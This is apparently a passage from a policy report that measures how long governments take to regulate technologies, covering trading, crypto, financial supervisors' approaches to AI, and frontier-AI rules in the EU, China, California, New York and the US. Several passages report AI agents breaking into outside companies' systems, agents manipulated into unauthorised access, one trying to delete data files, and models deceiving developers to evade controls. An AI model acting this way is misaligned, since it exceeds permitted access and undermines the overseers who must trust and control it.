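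Industry support also helps explain why the Market Access Rule succeeded and Regulation AT failed. Nearly all commenters supported the Market Access Rule's aim. Commenters on Regulation AT told the CFTC that it was too prescriptive, could duplicate firms' existing controls, and would cost more than it was worth.

Firms sometimes support rules because the rules keep competitors out. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, as saying that burdensome regulation "acts as a bit of a moat around our business".

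### Japan and the United States after Mt. Gox

When Mt. Gox failed, neither Japan nor the United States had a national regulator with the power to make exchanges protect customers' bitcoins. Japan's first law requiring this protection took effect 37 months later, and Congress still has not passed one.

Mt. Gox was a Tokyo company, so Japan had more reason to act, but this explains only the early years. FTX had an American founder and a US exchange, yet more than four years after it failed there is still no federal law. Industry opposition doesn't explain the recent delay well either, because Coinbase and other large companies support the Clarity Act.

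Two differences between Japan and the US remain. Japan has one financial regulator, while Congress has to divide crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, which is much of the purpose of the Clarity Act. A Japanese government with a majority in the Diet can usually pass its bills, and the exchange bill took less than three months, while in the US Senate, 49 votes out of 99 were not enough to start debate. We can't tell from one pair of countries which difference mattered more. New York, which also had one regulator and did not need a new law, took only 16 months.

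### Derivatives in 1998 and 2010

The CFTC tried to examine the swaps market in 1998 and failed, but in 2010 Congress ordered it to regulate that market. By then, the harm had been much larger than in 1998. Private banks had been able to rescue Long-Term Capital Management, but AIG needed public money.

Government agencies also stopped fighting each other. In 1998 the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC all opposed the CFTC, but in 2009 the US government promised other countries that it would require clearing.

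Party control also changed between 1998, when Republicans controlled Congress, and 2010, when Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency. Romano considers one-party control a possible reason why regulation grew more after 2008 than after the savings and loan crisis, when power was mostly divided.

But Democrats also controlled Congress and the presidency in 1994, when P&G announced its loss and GAO asked for legislation, and Congress passed none. Romano found that banking regulation mostly shrank in two periods of Democratic control without a crisis, 1950–52 and 1994–95. Democratic control was therefore probably not enough to produce new regulation without a disaster.

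The size of the harm seems to matter more to Congress than to agencies. The SEC approved the trading pauses even though most share prices had recovered within the hour. Congress has not passed a law on crypto exchanges, even after FTX collapsed. Unlike FTX's collapse, the AIG rescue put public money at risk, which may be what persuades Congress to act.

Clearing took another 32 months after Congress acted in 2010. Dodd-Frank required 243 rulemakings by eleven agencies, plus 67 studies, according to the law professors Dan Awrey and Judge in *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short*. They argue that rulemaking procedures assume regulators understand the market and can predict how it will react, so agencies spend too long trying to perfect rules for a system that keeps changing. The price bands fit their argument, since the exchanges started with an imperfect rule and corrected it.

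Lawsuits and changes of government mattered more after regulators proposed a rule than before. A new set of commissioners withdrew Regulation AT, and a court threw out the funding order for the audit trail, although brokers still had to report.

### Missing cases

People remember these thirteen cases because regulators wrote rules or fought publicly over them. If a technology caused losses and regulators did nothing, the incident is much less likely to appear in histories of regulation. A list like this one therefore makes binding rules look more certain and quicker than they are.

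If the list left out three incidents as old as the flash crash that never led to a main rule, adding them would raise the median delay for main rules from 121 to 130 months. Adding five instead would raise it to 227 months, or about 19 years. Nobody knows how many such incidents there are, and finding them would require a search of news reports and court records that did not start from the rules.

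The list also leaves out rules that prevented harm, which has the opposite effect. If MiCA's limits on large stablecoins prevent a disaster, that disaster will not appear in a table of incidents.

### What early and late action cost

Regulators who act early know less about what they are regulating, so a short delay is not always better. In *For Regulators, It's All About Timing*, the law professor Adriana Robertson compares crypto with two older products, money market funds and exchange-traded funds. Both older products needed exemptions from the SEC's usual rules for mutual funds, so at first a regulator could not easily have told which would cause trouble.

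Money market funds invest in short-term debt and let customers withdraw at any time, usually at a steady $1 a share. They grew in the 1970s because federal rules capped the interest banks could pay. Customers used them like bank accounts, though the funds had no deposit insurance. Some commentators recognised the danger of a run well before investors rushed to withdraw in September 2008.

By then the funds held trillions of dollars, and the industry fought off strict rules. Robertson suggests the modest reforms that followed may have worsened the next run, in March 2020. One reform let a fund suspend withdrawals if its easily sold assets ran low, which gave investors a reason to leave before that happened. The SEC abolished this provision in 2023.

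Exchange-traded funds turned out much better. The SEC approved them one company at a time from the early 1990s and didn't adopt a general rule until September 2019. New companies had to apply for an exemption and wait, but investors got a cheap and popular product that Robertson thinks has little downside for society. After the flash crash, the SEC only had to extend the trading pauses to these funds.

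If the SEC had refused both exemptions at the start, it would have prevented two runs on money market funds, but investors would also have gone without exchange-traded funds. By waiting, the SEC let money market funds grow too large for it to regulate strictly.

Robertson found no simple rule for when a market reaches that point, but she did find that regulators' options shrink as it grows. In crypto, she thinks the SEC has the better legal argument for applying existing securities law, but that delay helps the industry. Companies could hardly have complained about unfairness if the SEC had sued the first exchanges as soon as they opened. When the SEC sued Coinbase in 2023, the company had been in business for about eleven years.

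## How financial regulators have responded to AI in their own field

The agencies that wrote the rules on trading, derivatives and crypto now supervise firms that use AI. In June 2026 Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), cited studies that found more than 80 per cent of financial firms are adopting it. No AI system appears to have caused a financial incident comparable to the flash crash, so there is no regulatory delay to measure yet. But regulators have had several years to write binding rules before one happens, and they have mostly published guidance instead.

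### The United States

The SEC came closest to a new rule. On 26 July 2023 it proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to address conflicts of interest in the software they use with investors, including AI (Vedder Price, *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*, 2025). Suppose a trading app's customers buy more options when they get a phone alert in the evening, and options earn the broker more than shares do. An algorithm trained to raise revenue would send more alerts, even if most of those customers lost money. The proposal would have required the broker to find such conflicts and remove their effect, not just tell customers about them.

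The SEC defined the technology so broadly that critics said an ordinary spreadsheet could count. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, complained of "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. The proposal was one of 14 that the SEC withdrew, effective 17 June 2025 (SEC, 2025). It had been open for almost two years and never became binding.

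Brokers' existing duty to act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment still applies when software produces the recommendation. The SEC has also punished firms for exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024 two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about how they used AI.

Neither the SEC nor the CFTC appears to have proposed an AI rule in 2026. In December 2024, CFTC staff issued an advisory reminding firms that their existing duties apply when they use AI, but it created no new ones. FINRA takes a similar approach to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA expects firms to supervise AI-enabled dealings with customers as strictly as any others, according to *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall,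 2026). The report is not a rule, but FINRA can still use its rules on supervision and communications to penalize a broker whose chatbot misleads customers.

Bank supervisors left the newest AI out of their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money because it relies on a calculation that is wrong or that staff misuse. A credit model built on data from years of low unemployment, for example, may badly underestimate defaults in a recession. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They wrote that generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions on its own, were "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore outside the new guidance. A bank's own risk management should decide what controls such tools need, according to the footnote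 quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*.

The exclusion has limited legal effect because the guidance does not bind banks. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they will if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The agencies also said they would ask for information on AI models, a step that comes before any proposal.

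Bankers disagree about what the omission means. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left these systems out because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* stresses how much banks must now work out for themselves. The first article's explanation is plausible, since the 2011 guidance had been in place for 15 years. But banks now have the least official advice on the systems that supervisors probably find hardest to assess.

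### "Wait and see" in the United Kingdom

In January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, which estimate how firms would cope with a severe shock. It also wanted the Treasury to bring the largest AI and cloud providers under direct oversight by the end of 2026.

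Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge on 1 April. Her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) listed a discussion paper from 2022, a survey of firms every two years, round tables with banks and insurers, and a consortium of experts set up with the FCA in May 2025. When the Bank and the FCA asked in 2022 whether their rules needed to change, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had found no sign that firms were using generative or agentic AI in ways that would endanger the financial system as a whole, but it expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly".

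The Bank had been studying AI for years, but most of the items on its list were ways to learn about the technology. The closest to a requirement was a set of principles on model risk from 2023, which were written with AI in mind but apply to any kind of model. They are supervisory expectations, so a bank that ignores them risks trouble with its supervisor but does not automatically break a rule.

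Banks depend on a few technology companies that financial regulators do not supervise. In 2023 Parliament let the Treasury designate such companies as critical third parties, which must then meet the regulators' standards. The regulators published those rules in November 2024, and they took effect in January 2025. By April 2026, 15 months later, the Treasury had designated no companies, so the rules did not yet apply to anyone. Breeden said officials were still gathering evidence.

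Breeden partly agreed with the committee on stress tests. The Bank was studying a range of AI scenarios and adding AI to its tests of firms' cyber defences, but did not promise a separate AI stress test.

### What changed in the spring

Three months later, Breeden sounded less sure of the existing rules. In a speech on 30 June at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, she said, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Phoebe Seers of Reuters called this a potential shift, as the Bank of England had insisted for years that its frameworks were sufficient.

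AI models released that spring were much better at finding weaknesses in software. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, described a step change in cyber capabilities after evaluating Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) called this her most immediate concern for financial stability. Banks can use such models to find and repair flaws, but criminals can use them to attack. Attackers can also work backwards from a published repair to find the flaw, then target firms that have not yet installed the repair. But installing repairs in a hurry can cause failures, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024.

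Time was also short, because open models, which anyone can download, may lag the best closed ones by only four to eight months. Attackers might soon have similar tools without the developers' safeguards. In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury had published a joint statement on cyber resilience and frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, with practical steps for firms to prepare. The statement was advice, but firms already had binding duties to keep important services running through disruption.

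Breeden's doubts about the rules concerned trading and payments more than cyberattacks. Breeden said that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024, and perhaps faster since. If models had improved unexpectedly at hacking, they might do the same in markets, where firms still used autonomous AI mainly for low-risk work such as research. An agent that acts thousands of times a day also cannot wait for a person to approve each step.

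In trading, the worry is that many agents will respond to the same event in the same way. Suppose 20 funds use similar models, and each model reads the same news report and decides to sell £50 million of bank shares. Each order might pass its broker's checks, yet together the funds would be selling £1 billion at once. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of agents make them herd.

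Breeden asked whether markets needed circuit breakers, kill switches or similar measures to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI caused a meltdown. EU and UK rules already require each algorithmic trading firm to be able to cancel its own orders at once, so the new part would be a market-wide switch. A halt that applied only to AI failures would require someone to identify the cause within minutes, whereas the 2010 trading pauses depended only on price.

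If a customer asks an AI agent to book and pay for a holiday and it books the wrong one, the customer, the bank, the seller and the agent's developer could each argue that another of them should pay. The UK government plans to consult on how payment rules should treat AI agents.

The deputy governor was only asking questions in a speech and gave no dates, and the change was smaller than Reuters suggested. According to the April letter, the Bank was already considering whether it needed "further action or guardrails", and its Financial Policy Committee had by then asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. Still, now that a deputy governor has said publicly that the rules may not be enough, the Bank will find it harder to defend doing nothing after an incident.

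### Rathi and Buy Now Pay Later

Rathi went further than Breeden on 24 June, telling an industry conference that "legislation will never keep up" and that in some areas "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore". He thought the FCA should still write detailed rules in places, but rely more on helping firms through technological change and on its powers to examine whole markets. Rathi (2026), in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, gave Buy Now Pay Later as an example of acting before the law changes. It took about six years to come within the FCA's remit, he said, but the FCA "did not wait six years to intervene".

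Buy Now Pay Later lets a shopper split a purchase into a few interest-free payments, a form of short-term credit that UK law had exempted from regulation. In September 2020 the FCA commissioned a review from Christopher Woolard, its former interim chief executive, and his report in February 2021 called for regulation as a matter of urgency. The government agreed at once and published a draft law two years later, but did not finish it before the 2024 election. The next government started a new consultation, and the final order, made in July 2025, set 15 July 2026 as the date lenders would come under the FCA. That is five years and ten months after the FCA commissioned the review, so Rathi's figure is about right if measured from then. Measured from Woolard's report, it is five years and five months.

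The FCA did act much sooner, but only within the powers it had. In February 2022 it used general consumer law on unfair contracts to get four lenders, Clearpay, Klarna, Laybuy and Openpay, to change their terms, and some also agreed to refund certain late fees. It could also act against misleading advertisements. Until the new law, however, it could not make lenders check whether customers could afford to repay, or give customers the right to take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

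This history is weak evidence that legislation can never keep up, because the government only had to narrow one exemption for a simple product, and much of the delay came from changes of minister and priority. It better supports Rathi's other point, that a regulator can do something useful in the meantime. That approach is harder to apply to AI. The FCA could put pressure on Klarna because Klarna had contracts with the consumers the FCA wanted to protect. It can do the same to a bank that uses a faulty model, but it has no similar leverage over the company that built the model unless the Treasury designates that company as critical.

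### The Financial Stability Board and the G7

International bodies responded quickly in 2026, but with non-binding guidance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) first assessed AI in finance in 2017 and updated its work in 2024. At the request of the United States, which held the G20 presidency, it drafted 12 "sound practices" for financial firms. The FSB (2026) opened them to comment from 10 June to 22 July. It stated that they were not an international standard and that it had not developed them for the recent risks from frontier models, although some would help with those risks.

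On 17 June the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing the risks and opportunities of AI. They also asked the group's cyber experts to share information and identify good practice. The text, which Breeden quoted in the notes to her speech, contains no commitment to regulate.

In a letter to the G20 at the end of August, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, called on governments to make the safe release and deployment of frontier models a priority (FSB, 2026). Seers reported that many countries had no system for managing this. Bailey appealed to governments because financial regulators mostly cannot act on AI developers.

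The FSB published the final practices on 15 October, 127 days after the draft. The revisions gave more attention to AI agents, documentation and outside suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Under the practices, firms should assess the risks of an AI system before they use it, monitor it afterwards, and match human supervision to how independently it acts. In one case study, a large life insurer found during testing that its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems without permission, and one tried to delete data files.

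The practices may still affect firms. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expects them to influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their own controls with them. Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, chairs the FSB committee behind the practices, which cover AI agents. The Federal Reserve had left agents out of its own guidance six months earlier.

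In 2009, G20 leaders set a deadline for clearing derivatives, and the United States and Japan turned the pledge into law within about four years. The 2026 practices, by contrast, have no deadline, and no government has promised to adopt them. Bailey did write in his October letter that safe adoption of AI would remain on the FSB's agenda next year, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026).

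### Rules that already apply

Counting only rules written for AI could make regulators look slower than they are. Most financial rules are what regulators call technology-neutral, meaning they apply to an activity whatever tool the firm uses. If an AI agent at a US broker sent out a flood of mistaken orders, the broker would be answerable under the Market Access Rule, which has applied since 2011. The rule would predate the incident, as it did for Knight Capital.

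| Use of AI | Rule that already binds | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sending orders to US exchanges | Market Access Rule | Many firms selling at once, each within its limits |
| Algorithmic trading in the EU and UK | MiFID II, Article 17, and the UK version | The same herding across firms |
| Refusing a loan in the US | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, under which lenders must give specific reasons | Reasons that the lender cannot reliably extract from a complex model |
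| Messages to US brokerage customers | FINRA rules on supervision and communications | Conflicts of interest in software that steers customers without recommending anything |
| Paying on a UK customer's behalf | Rules on consent and refunds for unauthorised payments | Payments that the customer's agent made by mistake |
| AI supplied to UK banks by another company | Critical third party rules | Every supplier, until the Treasury designates one |

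The argument is strongest where one regulated firm uses AI and harms its own customers or balance sheet. The firm is responsible, a regulator can inspect it, and the rule does not depend on how the software works. Regulators also avoid writing rules for a product that may have changed by the time the rules take effect. This was one of Heath Tarbert's reasons for withdrawing Regulation AT.

The case for technology-neutral rules is much weaker for the dangers that most worried Breeden and Bailey. No single firm breaks a rule when many AI agents sell at once, and criminals who use a model to attack a bank will not follow the bank's rules. Financial regulators usually have no authority over the model's developer. Someone also has to decide what a technology-neutral rule requires of a new tool, and the US bank supervisors declined to do that for generative AI in April. The SEC's long dispute with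 crypto companies over which tokens were securities suggests that such decisions can take years.

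## Rules on general-purpose AI so far

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, and companies build them into many products. Financial regulators mostly have no power over the developers of these models, but other authorities do. China, the European Union and California already have binding rules for developers, and New York's are due to apply on 1 January 2027. The US Congress has passed no such law. Six large companies have instead made promises to the White House, with the first deadlines at the end of December 2026.

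### Which event starts the clock

The most common starting date is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on almost any subject. One independent analysis from 2026 compiled its own list of official actions on AI and counted 0.15 a month before the release and one a month afterwards. Its tests could not show whether public attention caused the new rules or whether laws, news coverage and new products grew together.

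ChatGPT's release was a product launch rather than an incident. Like Facebook's Libra announcement in 2019, it gave legislators a reason to hurry before the product had caused much harm. Counting from the release shows how long popular chatbots operated without rules written for them, so it is closer to measuring from first use than from an incident. An advantage of this starting point is that every government learned of ChatGPT at about the same time.

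Delays are shorter when counted from a specific harm, but each harm fits only one rule. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. A California law on companion chatbots, which requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, took effect on 1 January 2026, 14 months after the lawsuit. The law does not cover hacking or weapons, so the lawsuit would be a poor starting point for measuring delays in rules on those dangers.

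In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. This is the best starting point for measuring how quickly regulators respond with rules on the safety of advanced models, because the incident was public, has a known month and affected an outside company. Another event could be a reasonable choice, since the developer Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

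The EU's and California's rules for developers already applied by July 2026, so their delay measured from the break-in is negative. The Market Access Rule also already applied when Knight Capital failed. The break-in can therefore only be used to measure what governments do next. For the existing rules, ChatGPT's release is the only starting point that allows a comparison between countries.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

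Italy acted first, under an existing law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, lets national authorities stop a company from using personal data unlawfully. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. On 30 March Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the lack of an age check.

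Italy's data protection authority issued its order against OpenAI 120 days after ChatGPT's release and ten days after the data leak. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data and a question about users' age. Like the SEC after the flash crash, the authority acted quickly because it already had the power it needed. But that power covered only personal data, so the authority could not have made OpenAI test its models for dangerous abilities.

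### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few practices, set detailed duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, and left most other uses alone. It had no chapter on models that could be used for all of these purposes.

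The member states had begun to work on this gap before ChatGPT, and the text they agreed six days after its release briefly covered general-purpose systems. ChatGPT's popularity then led legislators to write a separate chapter on them. They reached a political agreement in December 2023 and adopted the Act on 13 June 2024.

Under that chapter, developers of general-purpose models must generally document how they built the models, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Because this threshold is not tied to particular products, it also covers models built after legislators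 wrote it.

The chapter applied from 2 August 2025, but Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine developers, did not (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

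The delay from ChatGPT is therefore 32, 44 or 56 months, depending on which date is counted. The 32-month figure matches the definition used for the financial cases, because developers of new models had to comply from that date. But for the first year, a developer that ignored the chapter risked no fine under it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in the last weeks of that first year.

### The Digital Omnibus

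The main duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, and to member states that were slow to set up the bodies that supervise and check AI systems. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties were due to start (ComplexDiscovery, *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*, 2026).

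The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring. For AI that forms part of products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. These dates are 16 and 12 months later than originally planned. They fall 79 and 87 months after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

The postponement also permanently reduces the number of systems that the rules cover, because a system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. For example, a company that starts selling recruitment software in October 2027 can keep selling it unchanged without complying, although under the original date the software would have had to comply from its first sale. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design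 doesn't change.

In 2016, legislators similarly postponed the whole MiFID II package by a year because its computer systems were not ready. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the AI Act. It was short, many companies wanted it, and a deadline was approaching, so it was much easier to pass than the original law.

Some duties went ahead on time. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are not human, and people who publish deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings) have had to label them. New AI systems must also add a machine-readable mark to what they generate. Developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the mark.

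### The ban on "nudification" apps

The Omnibus also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude image. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to a scandal that began in the last days of December 2025, when users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The scandal had become international by early January 2026.

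The Commission had proposed the Omnibus before the scandal, and the European Parliament added the ban in its amendments in March 2026 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Parliament and the member states agreed to the ban on 7 May (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). It applied from 2 December, about 11 months after the scandal.

Eleven months is fast for EU legislation. The ban was quick because legislators added it to a bill they already had to finish by August. A separate law would have had to start with a new Commission proposal. The 11 months also depend on which incident the count starts from. The ban took 38 months if counted from September 2023, when families in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had used an app to make and share nude images of more than 20 local girls.

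The ban covers systems meant to create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers general-purpose systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, if their developers have not taken reasonable precautions such as refusing requests or filtering results. A developer can therefore keep a model that is able to draw nudes, as long as the developer reliably prevents this misuse. The ban also applies to people who use any AI system to make such material.

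Companies that break the EU's ban on AI nudification face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the ban's first day, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites together had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. Green members of the European Parliament commissioned the research behind these figures. The ban's first day is too early to judge enforcement, and the Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop these tools from spreading. But a small website with unknown owners is harder to fine than a bank, so the date the ban took effect may be a poor guide to when conduct changes.

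### China

China issued its first rules on this kind of AI on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. They covered "deep synthesis", the official term for software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video, and required providers to label the results. The rules applied from 10 January 2023, 41 days after ChatGPT's release, but that gap doesn't show how fast regulators responded to ChatGPT because they had finished the rules before it came out.

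The labelling duties in these rules suited chatbots as well as fake videos, so Neuillé (2025) goes too far in arguing, in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, that ChatGPT made the rules obsolete almost at once, down to the terminology. But the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, clearly considered them insufficient. It published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, and the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023, 258 days (about eight and a half months) after ChatGPT's release.

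China's measures make companies that offer generative AI to the public there responsible for what it produces. The companies must use lawful training data and, if a service could influence public opinion, pass a security assessment. AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public is exempt. The measures also ban content that challenges the state, so part of their aim is political control.

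The regulator could move quickly because it did not need a legislative vote and could reuse the labelling and registration systems from its earlier rules. It also called the measures "interim", so it could correct them later, much as the SEC introduced its trading pauses as a trial.

### California and New York

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate the developers of frontier models. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which applied from 1 January 2026, 37 months after ChatGPT's release. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

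These developers must publish their plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and follow them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not set a safety standard, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

California's duty to report AI incidents is narrow, because most of the incidents the law defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe. If an AI agent broke into another company and hurt nobody, it would probably count only if the model had also deceived its own developer to evade controls, in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe. Deception that a test was designed to provoke would not count. The law was already binding when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, but it's doubtful that it required a report.

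New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to apply from 1 January 2027, 49 months after ChatGPT's release. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The act sets up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which wrote the BitLicense for crypto exchanges.

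Both laws could be short-lived. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House has also proposed a national framework that would override state laws and create no new regulator, according to the AI policy database AGORA's entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The framework was still a proposal in July 2026, and only Congress or a court could override the state laws.

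### Federal action without a statute

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release. It required developers to share safety test results with the government, but otherwise relied heavily on voluntary commitments, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later. A president can impose a duty by order much faster than Congress can by law, but the next president can revoke it just as fast.

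Congress has acted against one harm from generative AI. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, websites have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act applies to the people who publish the images and the sites that host them, while the EU's ban also applies to the companies that make the software.

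Federal policy towards AI developers relies on cooperation. An order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. The government had not published the framework by September, when advocacy groups asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The order also told the Treasury and two security agencies to work with companies, on a voluntary basis, to find and fix software flaws.

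### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign. The accord came two to three months after the break-in at Hugging Face. The companies promised to try to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

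The Accord describes four layers of control. Developers should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all three and make sure the company fixes any problems.

This closely resembles how US law treats listed companies' accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers must assess the company's financial controls, an outside auditor must check them at larger companies, and an independent board committee must oversee the auditor. An executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can also go to prison, and a public body writes auditing standards and inspects the auditors. But the Accord has no penalties, and auditors have no agreed standard for examining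 an AI model.

The Accord is not legally binding. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The promises could have some indirect legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that advertised an audit it had never had would risk a penalty for the false claim, but one that openly abandoned its promise might face no penalty.

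The Accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the White House announced some after its AI task force met the companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give the details:

| Deadline | What the companies will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
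| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check whether the company is keeping its promises | Whether the committee meets |

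The companies could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had finished examining any model. The dates still make the promises easier to check, since by February anyone can ask each company who its auditor is.

Voluntary schemes in finance have had mixed results. The securities firms' 1995 framework for derivatives removed the urgency for a law, and the SEC's voluntary principles for exchanges' computer systems took 26 years to become binding. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force, led the SEC in 2019, when it proposed to penalise the exchanges for further delays to the audit trail. The task force cannot propose a comparable penalty under the Accord.

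### An attempt to measure AI delays systematically

The independent analysis that counted official actions on AI also measured how long governments took to respond to six milestones in language models, self-driving vehicles and protein structure prediction. It tracked responses to each in China, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States until 31 December 2025.

Each milestone has three dates: the announcement of the new capability (T0), the first official document that recognised it (T1) and the first binding rule that applied to it (T2). The recognition lag is T1 − T0, the response lag is T2 − T1, and the total lag is their sum. For ChatGPT in the EU, T0 is November 2022, T1 is the Commission's proposal of April 2021 and T2 is August 2025. The recognition lag is −19 months, the response lag is 51 months and the total is 32. Separating the two lags shows that governments often recognised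 a technology early but took years to apply binding rules to it.

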